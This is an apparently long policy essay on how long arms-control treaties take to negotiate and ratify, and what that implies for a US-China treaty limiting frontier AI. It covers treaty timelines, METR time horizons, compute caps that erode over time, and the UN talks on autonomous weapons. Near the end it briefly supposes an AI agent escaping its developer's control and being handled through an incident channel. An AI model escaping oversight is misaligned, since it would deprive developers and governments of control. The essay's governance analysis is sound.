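The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), the Arms Control Association (a Washington research and advocacy group), and Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*. Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts. When a UN body handled the talks and there was no clear opening session, the count starts from the first official draft, UN resolution or working group.

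| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Years from talks to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4.8 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 6.6 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 2.8 |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 2.5 |
| SALT II | November 1972 | June 1979 | Never | 6.6 |
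| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12.8 |
| INF Treaty | October 1980 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 7.2 |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 9.1 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | December 2008 | August 2010 | 1.8 |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 0.9 |

The median time from the start of talks to signature is 5.7 years, and the range is 11 months to nearly 13 years. For the nine treaties that took effect, ratification then added a median of 20 months.

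The median depends heavily on the starting date used for each treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took under three years if we count from the first American draft in August 1965. So did the INF Treaty, counting from January 1985, when talks resumed after a Soviet walkout. Changing only those two dates cuts the median to 2.9 years. Other starting dates make the wait longer. Bennett dates the first draft of a chemical weapons treaty to 1968, more than 24 years before signature. The United States proposed the SALT talks in December 1966, but the Soviet Union avoided a clear answer until May 1968, according to *SALT Treaties*. Richard Nixon ordered a long review after he took office in January 1969, as FAS's *SALT 1* describes, and the talks opened that November. SALT I took 2.5 years from the opening of the talks, but 5.4 years from the American proposal.

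The two fastest treaties had advantages that a limit on frontier AI would lack. New START replaced an earlier treaty between the same two countries and reused parts of its inspection system. The Convention on Cluster Munitions was negotiated quickly, without the United States, Russia or China. An AI agreement would have no earlier treaty to build on, and it would achieve little without the United States and China.

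Tables like this one also leave out negotiations that failed, because these have no signature date. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* notes that the earliest attempts to halt the growth of strategic arms came to nothing. At least six efforts belong on a list of failures:

- the missile freeze that the United States proposed in 1964
- the ban on anti-satellite weapons
- the inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention
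- START III, which Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin outlined in 1997
- a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, which has been stuck in a UN conference for decades
- the one-year freeze on warheads that Washington and Moscow discussed in 2020, which failed over verification

If we add these six failures to the ten treaties and treat each as taking forever, the median rises from 5.7 years to about eight. If there were ten failures instead of six, half of all the attempts would never have reached a signature. The table covers only successful negotiations, so it understates how long a new attempt is likely to take.

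### The test ban, 1958 to 1963

Negotiators wrote the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, after they had failed for nearly five years to agree on a stronger one. Supporters of quick diplomacy often cite the treaty because it was written so quickly.

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was alarming people around the world. In 1954 an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The Soviet Union proposed a test ban the following year, but as part of a plan that would also have closed every foreign military base. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, regard the arms proposals of those years as mostly propaganda.

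Serious work began in the summer of 1958, when scientists from both sides met in Geneva. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing and opened talks on 31 October.

The talks soon stalled over inspections. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union thought the inspectors would be spies and demanded an effective veto over their visits. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that new American data also made the scientists' report look too optimistic. The data turned out to be misleading, but by then the argument had reopened.

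By the spring of 1960 the three governments had agreed in outline to ban all nuclear tests except small underground ones, and had left the number of inspections for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the chance of an agreement. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record.

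By then the two sides disagreed mainly about how many inspections to allow each year. The United States had wanted about 20, came down to between eight and ten, and might have accepted five or six. The Soviet Union offered two or three at most. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both sides keener on a deal, but after months of further bargaining they still hadn't agreed on a number. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

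On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests. Countries could detect each other's explosions in the air, under water and in space from outside, so the ban needed no on-site inspections. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says this narrower scope made the treaty possible. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, the negotiators had a text by 25 July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August. It took effect on 10 October. ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomacy, attributes the speed to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation.

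The United States had suggested a limited test ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the main change in 1963 was that Khrushchev accepted one. He and John F. Kennedy reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which they had been arguing about. Kennedy also won over his generals by promising them a vigorous programme of underground testing. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers kept developing new warheads through underground tests for three more decades. With the fallout mostly gone, the public lost interest in a complete ban. Diplomats finished one only in 1996, and it has still not come into force.

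A similar agreement on AI would cover only what each side can observe from outside. It might be quick to negotiate, but it could leave out the training of frontier models.

### How fast AI is moving

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

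METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May 2026, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR could not give a more exact estimate because most of its tasks are too short for the newest models. To measure a model's time horizon, it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail at, but few of its tasks are longer than 16 hours. One or two lucky results can therefore change the estimate a great deal, and METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to create, because someone has to pay experts to spend days or weeks on each.

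Estimates of the growth rate vary with the period. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days from 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate. Anthropic's estimate in June was also about four months.

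If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months of negotiation. Over four years (48 months), they would double 12 times at the faster rate and about seven times at the slower one.

| Length of talks | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months (New START) | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold |
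| 4 years | 116-fold | 4,100-fold |
| 8 years | 13,400-fold | 17 million-fold |

Starting from 16 hours, or two working days, a 116-fold increase would bring the horizon to about 11 months of one person's work, and a 4,100-fold increase to more than 30 years. The difference between the two rates matters little over the 11 months that New START took, but over four years it leads to a roughly 35-fold gap.

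These figures don't measure danger, since a task that takes an expert one afternoon could help a terrorist, and months of work on tax returns could be harmless. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check. A model that fails half the time may be no use for a job where one mistake would do serious damage.

The table isn't a forecast either. Nobody has experience of a 30-year task horizon, and it isn't clear what one would mean. Growth could slow if developers run short of money, chips or electricity, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. But the arithmetic does show that negotiators can't assume the systems they discuss at the start of talks will still be the important ones at the end.

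### One estimate for an AI treaty

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would need to agree on a treaty limiting dangerous training runs. The treaty would rely on inspections and on monitoring features in chips, and its members would stop exporting AI hardware to countries outside it. His best guess was about four years, and he was 90% confident it would take between two and eight.

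He started from five groups of past agreements and gave each a weight.

| Group | Weight | Average years of negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on major types of nuclear weapon | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer non-nuclear states | 20% | 9.4 |
| Treaties among many countries since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Security treaties among many countries that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

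The weighted average is 4.5 years. The inspection agreements account for nearly two of those years, and without them the average would be 3.3. A lower figure would be reasonable for someone who thinks an AI treaty would need simpler inspections than nuclear material does.

Guest shortened the estimate slightly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. He also saw reasons for delay, since governments might wait to learn which safety measures worked, AI would be harder to verify than most weapons, and countries have made fewer agreements since the Cold War. He expected little further delay after signature, and gave a 70% chance that the parties would be mostly following the treaty within six months, although some verification methods could take much longer to build.

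The four years begin only once the public and policymakers in the two countries are worried enough about extreme risks to make drastic measures politically possible. Guest thought serious talks would start within months of that point, if they started at all. Even with that level of worry, and at least ten specialists campaigning hard for a treaty, he put the chance of serious talks at only about 40%. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow.

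He also defined "serious" talks as ones that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first, so his estimate, like the table of treaties, only covers how long successful negotiations take. The dialogue that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to in 2026 doesn't meet his conditions, because neither government is seeking a cap on training.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Whether four years is too long depends on when very powerful AI arrives. If the United States and China started serious talks in January 2027, they would sign in January 2031 on Guest's central estimate, with a 90% range of 2029 to 2035.

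| Forecast | Date | Compared with signing in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users on "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | More than two years earlier |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic on AI that builds its successor without human help | About 60% likely by the end of 2028 | At least two years earlier |
| Metaculus users on the "first general AI system" | October 2032 | Nearly two years later |
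| Superforecasters' median for AGI | 2047 | About 16 years later |
| Experts' median for AGI | 2050 | About 19 years later |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and its figures here date from July 2026. The Decoder reported Clark's estimate in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (May 2026). The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

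The forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. The institute's panel estimated when AI will outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its medians assume that this happens before 2100. "Weakly general AI" is a much lower bar. A company founder may also have commercial reasons to expect rapid progress, or may know more about what is coming. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The philosopher Toby Ord, however, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks today's language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

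If Clark is right, a treaty negotiated at the usual speed would probably come too late to govern the first AI that can improve itself. People who want binding limits conclude that governments should prepare the treaty text and inspections now, or agree to a cruder treaty first. Opponents of arms control can draw the opposite conclusion from the same dates, since a country that expects superintelligence within two years and a treaty within four might decide to put its effort into defence instead.

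Governments don't know whether the slow or the fast forecasts are right. If the slow ones are, there is a good case for only holding talks for now. With 20 years available, the two countries could compare test methods, build trust and still have enough time to negotiate a treaty twice. A limit adopted early would also hold back useful products for years before it prevented any disaster. But drafting a treaty too early would do much less harm than drafting it too late. A draft that goes unused until 2045 wastes some diplomats' time, while governments without a draft may have no treaty ready when they need one if the fast forecasts are right.

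### A limit that weakens with age

A treaty can go out of date even if everyone obeys it. SALT I, for example, capped launchers but not warheads, and missiles with multiple warheads spread afterward. A cap on compute would similarly weaken as algorithms improved.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI researchers estimated a similar rate in 2024, finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

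| Years after the cap | What a run at the cap achieves would originally have taken | Cap needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²³ |

After two years, a training run within the limit could produce a model that once took nine times as much compute. After about three and a half years, it could match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. If negotiators set the limit at the start of a four-year negotiation, it would allow such a model by the time the treaty was signed.

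Lowering the cap each year would solve this problem but make violations harder for inspectors to detect. At the working speed used earlier, 8,100 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five weeks. Four years later, 100 of them could reach the reduced cap in the same time, and they would fit in an ordinary office building.

The factor of three is uncertain and won't apply equally to every model. Some improvements help only in very large training runs, which a cap would prevent, so algorithms might improve more slowly under a treaty. Improvements made after the main training run would weaken the cap faster. Either way, a fixed cap will soon be outdated, and a treaty would need a way to change it without renegotiating the whole treaty.

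### Would a crisis speed things up?

People who think four years is too pessimistic often argue that governments move quickly when they are frightened. Bennett's research partly supports them, since he found that the great majority of successful arms control treaties responded to a disaster or an urgent threat. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and signed the test ban less than two months later.

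But Bennett also found that most treaties had been in preparation for years, sometimes decades, before they became politically possible. Because he mainly studied agreements that governments completed, his cases can't show how often a crisis produces no agreement.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a good test of how fast diplomacy can move, since they shocked almost every government at once. On 28 September, 17 days later, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which required every country to freeze terrorists' assets, make financing them a crime and deny them refuge. A treaty against financing terrorism had been open for signature since January 2000, but only four countries had joined by the time of the attacks. By April 2002, it had the 22 it needed to take effect.

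Even after the September 2001 attacks, the Security Council avoided defining terrorism. UN talks on a comprehensive terrorism treaty, which had begun before the attacks, were still deadlocked over the definition two decades later. Fear also helped end an existing arms limit, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Arms Control Association explains that the United States withdrew in June 2002 because it thought the treaty hindered defence against missiles from terrorists or "rogue" states. George W. Bush had wanted to leave before the attacks, but they made his case easier to argue.

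In May 2002, eight months after the September 11 attacks, the United States and Russia signed a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals. The Congressional Research Service notes that Bush had planned to make the cuts anyway and put them in a treaty only because Russia insisted. The treaty had no verification measures.

The great powers moved fastest in 2001 when they were restricting somebody else and had a text ready to use. A catastrophic cyberattack by criminals using AI might have a similar effect. The United States and China could quickly agree to keep certain models out of private hands, because neither would lose much by it. But a cap on frontier training would restrict their own companies and armed forces. If one country's AI had harmed the other, they might spend the first weeks arguing about whether the harm was deliberate.

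The AI incidents of 2026 were far less serious than the attacks of 2001, and the diplomatic response has been correspondingly modest. In November, officials had still not settled the details of an incident channel. A much bigger disaster might persuade both governments to accept real limits, but it could be the kind of disaster the limits were meant to prevent.

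## Why multilateral talks and ratification stall

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, much longer than they have discussed frontier AI, but they still haven't started negotiating a treaty. This is partly because the talks run by consensus, which lets one country block the rest, and partly because some powerful countries don't want limits. Any treaty would then have to be ratified under each country's own rules. Better rules might lead to a quick agreement on AI if the current ones cause most of the delay, but they would help much less if the main problem is that countries are unwilling.

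### The convention and its consensus rule

Nobody approves an autonomous weapon's individual strikes, so the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose operator chooses every target is not an autonomous weapon, and a weapon can be autonomous without using AI.

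The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The limits are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other weapons, and each country chooses which protocols to accept. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably become another protocol.

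The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that any deal is therefore likely to be limited to terms every party accepts. But the rule also gives the big military powers a reason to take part, because nobody can outvote them, and a treaty without them would cover few of the weapons.

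### Twelve years of talks

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 governments agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because responsibility can't pass to a machine.

The group's instructions have changed slowly since it began.

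| Year | What the parties asked experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions raised by the technology |
| 2016 | Build on the informal meetings |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding |

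The 2023 wording let governments draft the contents of a possible treaty without agreeing that there would be one. A Dutch diplomat called it "a carefully crafted formula" (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The 2021 wording is in a report by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2022).

From 2024, the group's Dutch chair revised a draft of these elements after each round of comments. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus, though diplomats had told Reuters that morning that American and Russian opposition might prevent it.

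Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to four. A year later, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a second one, which arranged further consultations in New York. In October 2026, 163 countries voted in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States and Israel joined the same three countries in opposing it, and China was among nine that abstained. The French analyst Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in *The Straits Times* ("Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'"), describes China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

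### The weapons spread meanwhile

In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones used in Libya in 2020 could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that they had killed anyone while operating that way. Since then, armed forces have used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Reuters' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

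It is harder to say how often a machine has chosen a target by itself. Activists say drones have done so in some conflicts, though no army has deployed such weapons widely. Outsiders usually can't tell from footage of a strike whether an operator approved it. An army could also let its drones attack on their own after they lose radio contact and still describe them as under human control.

Delay makes a ban harder to achieve. In 2014 governments were discussing weapons that few armies relied on. By 2026 a ban would have required some of them to give up weapons that their soldiers were using or expected to need soon.

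### Geneva, November 2026

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) hold a review conference every five years. Before the seventh, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, they had several plans for talks on AI weapons to choose from. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

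On the first day, the conference couldn't adopt an agenda because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, suspended the meeting before noon and was still looking for a solution six hours later. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. Delegates reached a final decision at about five in the morning on 21 November.

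Most parties wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", Thöni said, according to a Yeni Şafak report citing Swiss broadcasting. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument, a word the 2021 mandate had already used. "Negotiate" would have implied that governments were now bargaining over a treaty, whereas a government could agree to "elaborate" a text and still insist that it should only be guidance.

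Under the old mandates, the experts worked on "possible measures" and then on "elements". The new mandate goes further by requiring them to produce an instrument and make recommendations on its legal status. They could recommend a binding protocol but don't have to, and any of the 128 parties can still block the result in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. She told reporters that the path to one was "still open", according to Anews. She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how countries were applying the existing rules, at a time when more civilians were dying in wars.

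The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained of a "watered-down mandate". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, explained the lack of progress by saying that "diplomats are very slow".

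Nakamitsu compares the text with the mandates of 2021 and 2023, while the campaigners compare it with what most governments had asked for. Her comparison shows that the consensus process can make progress. But it took five years to get from "possible measures" to an instrument of unknown legal status, and the weapons came into use during that time.

### The objectors' reasons

Russia, the United States and Israel all argue that the existing laws of war are enough to govern autonomous weapons. Those laws require armed forces, whatever weapons they use, to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* reports that Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian foreign ministry told the conference that these rules fully apply to autonomous weapons and need no updating.

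Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that Moscow also fears that a treaty aimed at killer robots would cover highly automated systems already in service. This is a reasonable concern. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for a human, who would be too slow, and a careless definition might ban them. Kozyulin wants governments to agree on the definition before they set a deadline for a treaty.

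The American position on autonomous weapons has changed little in five years. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported that Washington rejected a binding agreement in December 2021 and proposed a code of conduct. In 2022 the United States and five allies submitted a proposal on how existing law limits these weapons. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating a binding treaty while countries disagreed so fundamentally was "likely to fail". The United States prefers weapons tests, legal reviews and rules for use, and says that autonomy could make attacks more precise.

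Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much to each army's judgment. A commander must judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and can't do so properly without knowing where or when the weapon will strike. A specific rule might limit the area a weapon may search, or how long it may operate alone. The objectors could accept such rules in principle, but would have to explain them to soldiers who wanted fewer restrictions. The two years of talks will test whether the objectors are worried mainly about bad definitions or about any binding limit.

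Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey supported only a politically binding document without the force of a treaty, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, a Russian-language account of the Guardian's reporting. Most of these countries have large arms industries and worry about better-armed neighbours, so a treaty that Russia refused to join could be worse for them than no treaty.

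### Getting a treaty through the Senate

A country usually isn't bound by a treaty it has signed until it also ratifies it. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve. When all 100 are present, 34 can block a treaty even if the president and the other 66 support it.

The table shows how the Senate has dealt with some of the main arms control treaties.

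| Treaty | Signed | Senate vote | For–against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | September 1963 | 80–19 |
| SALT II | June 1979 | None | – |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | May 1988 | 93–5 |
| START I | July 1991 | October 1992 | 93–6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 74–26 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | October 1999 | 48–51 |
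| New START | April 2010 | December 2010 | 71–26 |

The US Senate has sometimes acted quickly, approving the Limited Test Ban Treaty in seven weeks and the INF Treaty in less than six months. But SALT II never reached a vote, because Jimmy Carter asked senators to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear test explosions everywhere, including underground. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign it, but Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it for two years. Democrats kept demanding a vote, and in the autumn of 1999 the Republican leadership gave them one at about two weeks' notice, knowing the treaty would lose. Sixty-two senators asked for a postponement, but a few opponents wouldn't agree.

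Opponents mainly argued that monitors might miss very small explosions, so another country could cheat, and that American warheads might become unreliable without tests. Supporters answered that the United States had already stopped testing in 1992 and had the most advanced methods for checking warheads without explosions, so a ban would restrict other countries more. The treaty got 48 votes, which would have been too few even if it had needed only a simple majority.

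The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also has an unusually demanding condition for taking effect. It must be ratified by all 44 countries that took part in the final talks and had nuclear reactors or research programmes when it was drafted. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Any one of the 44 can block the treaty, much as any party can block a decision in Geneva.

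The two-thirds rule can still defeat a treaty that most senators support. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN treaty on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of approval. A treaty limiting frontier AI could easily fail the same way. It would restrict some of the country's most valuable companies, and senators would hear much the same two complaints as they did about the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, that China could cheat and that America needed to keep improving its AI.

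### China's process

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, ratifies important treaties. It doesn't defy the Communist Party leadership in public, so the real decision comes before a treaty reaches the committee. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues attribute Chinese delays mainly to strategic calculation and to bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies.

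Outsiders see little of the bargaining over treaties inside China's government. China signed the nuclear test ban in September 1996 but still hasn't ratified it, and many analysts think it is waiting for the United States. It joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales, in 2020, a year after Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw its signature. The leadership can therefore join a treaty once it sees an advantage. If China delayed ratifying an AI treaty, the reason would be hard to identify. The delay might reflect a quarrel between ministries, a decision to wait for the US Senate or a wish to keep building AI.

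### Does treaty design explain the gap?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied whether badly designed agreements had larger ratification gaps, their term for the share of a treaty's signatories that haven't ratified it. They used the Uppsala database of 128 arms control agreements described earlier, and measured how intrusive each agreement was by counting its verification mechanisms. They also looked at whether it had procedures for dealing with violations and disputes, and whether it was between two countries or many.

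None of these features had a statistically significant relation to the gap. Agreements with more verification mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps, but this could be chance. There was no sign in the data that strict inspections frighten governments away after they have signed, which matters for AI because people who doubt inspections often say that strict ones would do so.

The nonsignificant result is fair evidence against a strong effect but little evidence about whether there is a weak one. If all 128 agreements were included and the data met the test's assumptions, a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, would have to be at least 0.17 in either direction to count as significant. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.25 about four times in five, but one of 0.1 only about one time in five.

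The data are also less informative than the number 128 suggests. The gap is concentrated in a few agreements, so most of the others have little variation to explain. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, one of those few, shows 100% because negotiators designed it as a political agreement that would avoid the Senate. Counting mechanisms is also a crude measure, since one inspector who can enter any building may worry a government more than five kinds of routine report.

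A bigger problem is that the sample leaves out agreements that were never signed. Governments rarely sign a treaty whose inspections they consider unacceptable. The United States rejected the inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention before anyone could sign it, so the protocol has no gap between signing and ratification to measure. If strict verification stops agreements from being signed, a study of signed agreements can't show that effect.

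The gap also gives every country equal weight. About 95% of the test ban's signatories have ratified it, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them. An AI treaty with a gap of only 2% could still fail if the missing countries were the United States and China.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics probably explains the gap. This is plausible, but their test doesn't measure politics, so the conclusion rests on earlier research and on cases such as the Senate's rejection of the test ban. They point out that the longer a treaty waits, the more likely a new government is to take over and drop it. They also warn against applying their result to AI too confidently, because companies, unlike armies, can sometimes move to a country with looser rules.

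### Procedure or unwillingness?

Procedure has delayed the autonomous weapons talks. Russia's objection to observers took up the start of the November conference. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Without the consensus rule, the majority could have begun negotiations years ago.

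But the convention's parties have also moved quickly under the same rule. They agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, less than two years after their experts first met on the subject. Armies had hardly begun to deploy such lasers, and the United States dropped its objections shortly before the final conference. Autonomous weapons are negotiated under the same procedure but have much greater military value.

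Supporters of a treaty also have ways around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, which now means 65 of them, can call a conference to consider a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. But some of them might not ask for a conference, and a conference held under the convention might well work by consensus again. Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as other governments did over cluster munitions. They keep returning to Geneva, which suggests that they want the main military powers to join, and no voting rule can force a country to accept a treaty.

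The objectors had no veto in the First Committee in New York but still voted against negotiations, which supports the same conclusion. A report by SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, likewise found some common ground between states but said that progress would take more political will. Human Rights Watch (2026) accuses some governments of "weaponizing" the consensus rule. On that account, much of the procedural delay, such as the day spent arguing about observers, happens because some governments don't want a treaty.

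The evidence therefore suggests that unwillingness is the main cause, at least for the countries whose participation matters most. Procedure affects how easily they can refuse. In Geneva, Russia and the United States could block a mandate without having to stay outside a popular treaty, and the Senate's rules let one committee chairman delay the test ban for two years before it came to a vote. Reforms might make refusal more politically damaging, but the 1999 vote shows that this can achieve little when opposition is strong.

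A deal on frontier AI between the United States and China wouldn't need the consent of 126 other countries, so it would avoid the worst of the consensus problem. If it were a treaty, it would still need the votes of about 67 senators, and China's leaders would have to expect the Senate to approve it before they gave up anything of value.

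## Faster forms of agreement and what they leave out

A treaty on frontier AI could take years to negotiate and then fail in the Senate. There are faster approaches, but each saves time by leaving something out. States have sometimes agreed to talk without limiting weapons, disarmed by public announcement, walked out of deadlocked negotiations, or signed treaties whose limits they could tighten later. Some researchers have already drafted an AI treaty so that governments will have a text ready if they ever want one.

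### A hotline and rules for warships

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. That December the United States proposed a direct link to Moscow. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It carried typed messages because speech is easier to mishear or mistranslate.

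The hotline agreement took only six months because it limited no weapons and needed no inspectors. Each side could check the line by sending test messages, and the president didn't have to ask the Senate for approval. The hotline helped in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to the ship, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war.

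The planned US–China incident channel could do the same when an AI agent escapes. But Chinese investigators might be unable to confirm an AI company's account of what its agent was doing, whereas Soviet forces could watch the American aircraft. The channel also works only if the other side answers, and China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

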